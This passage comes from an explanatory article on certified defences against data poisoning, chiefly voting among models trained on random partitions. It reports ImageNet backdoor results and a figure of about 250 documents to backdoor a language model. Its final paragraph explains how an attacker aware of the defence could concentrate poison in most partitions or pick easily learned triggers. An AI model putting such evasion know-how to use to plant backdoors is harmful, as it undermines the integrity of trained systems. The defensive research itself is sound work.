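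### Voting against attacks beyond the radius

Certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a model, but the attacks above need dozens or hundreds. If it takes about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor a language model of any size, an attacker would have to plant about 750 when the data is divided at random among three models. The certificate for three models covers only one edit, so it would not capture most of this protection.

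Wang and Feizi's ImageNet experiments allow a rough test of this idea. The table shows the number of images with a one-pixel trigger divided by the number of models.

| Models | Poisoned images | Poisoned images per model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281 | 1,281 | 67.36% |
| 3 | 3,843 | 1,281 | 75.04% |
| 4 | 3,843 | 961 | 66.90% |
| 7 | 3,843 | 549 | 29.08% |
| 9 | 3,843 | 427 | 16.93% |
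| 3 | 1,281 | 427 | 15.45% |
| 16 | 3,843 | 240 | 2.13% |
| 7 | 1,281 | 183 | 1.91% |

The attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned images each model received. With 427 per model, it succeeded about equally often against three models as against nine, although the share of poisoned data was three times as high with nine. The pattern is not exact, since 384 poisoned images had almost no effect on a single model trained on the whole data set.

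Voting gave less protection against the larger patch. With 64 poisoned images, the attack's success rate fell from 85.22% against one model to 56.71% against a vote of 16, each trained on about four of the poisoned images. With 128, it fell from 95.04% to 83.50%, and with 384 or more, the vote gave almost no protection. A model trained on fewer images apparently needs fewer poisoned ones to learn a conspicuous trigger, so the number needed per model is not constant here.

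Wang and Feizi call the mechanism behind the protection "poisoning overfitting", because a model may memorise its few poisoned examples without learning to respond to the trigger on new inputs. Without this effect, dividing the data at random would not help against a large attack, because each model's training data would contain the same proportion of poisoned examples as the full dataset, and each model would learn the same backdoor.

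Other tests also found protection beyond the radius. Wang and Feizi cite an earlier benchmark in which DPA and Finite Aggregation did fairly well compared with other defences, including against attacks that leave the labels correct. Ghitu and Wicker found that a vote among 20 language models resisted an attack far beyond its radius, though shorter training may explain part of the resistance.

An attacker who knows the defence could do better by concentrating the poison in just over half of the partitions. With three models, 1,281 poisoned images would then give two of them about 640 each instead of 427. The pixel-sum hash in the original version of DPA makes this easy. Wang and Feizi used a weighted sum with random weights, which makes the partitions harder to manipulate if the developer keeps the weights secret. DPA's certificate doesn't depend on that secrecy, but protection beyond the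 radius may depend on it. Attackers could also look for triggers that models learn from very few examples, and the larger patch is already close to being one.
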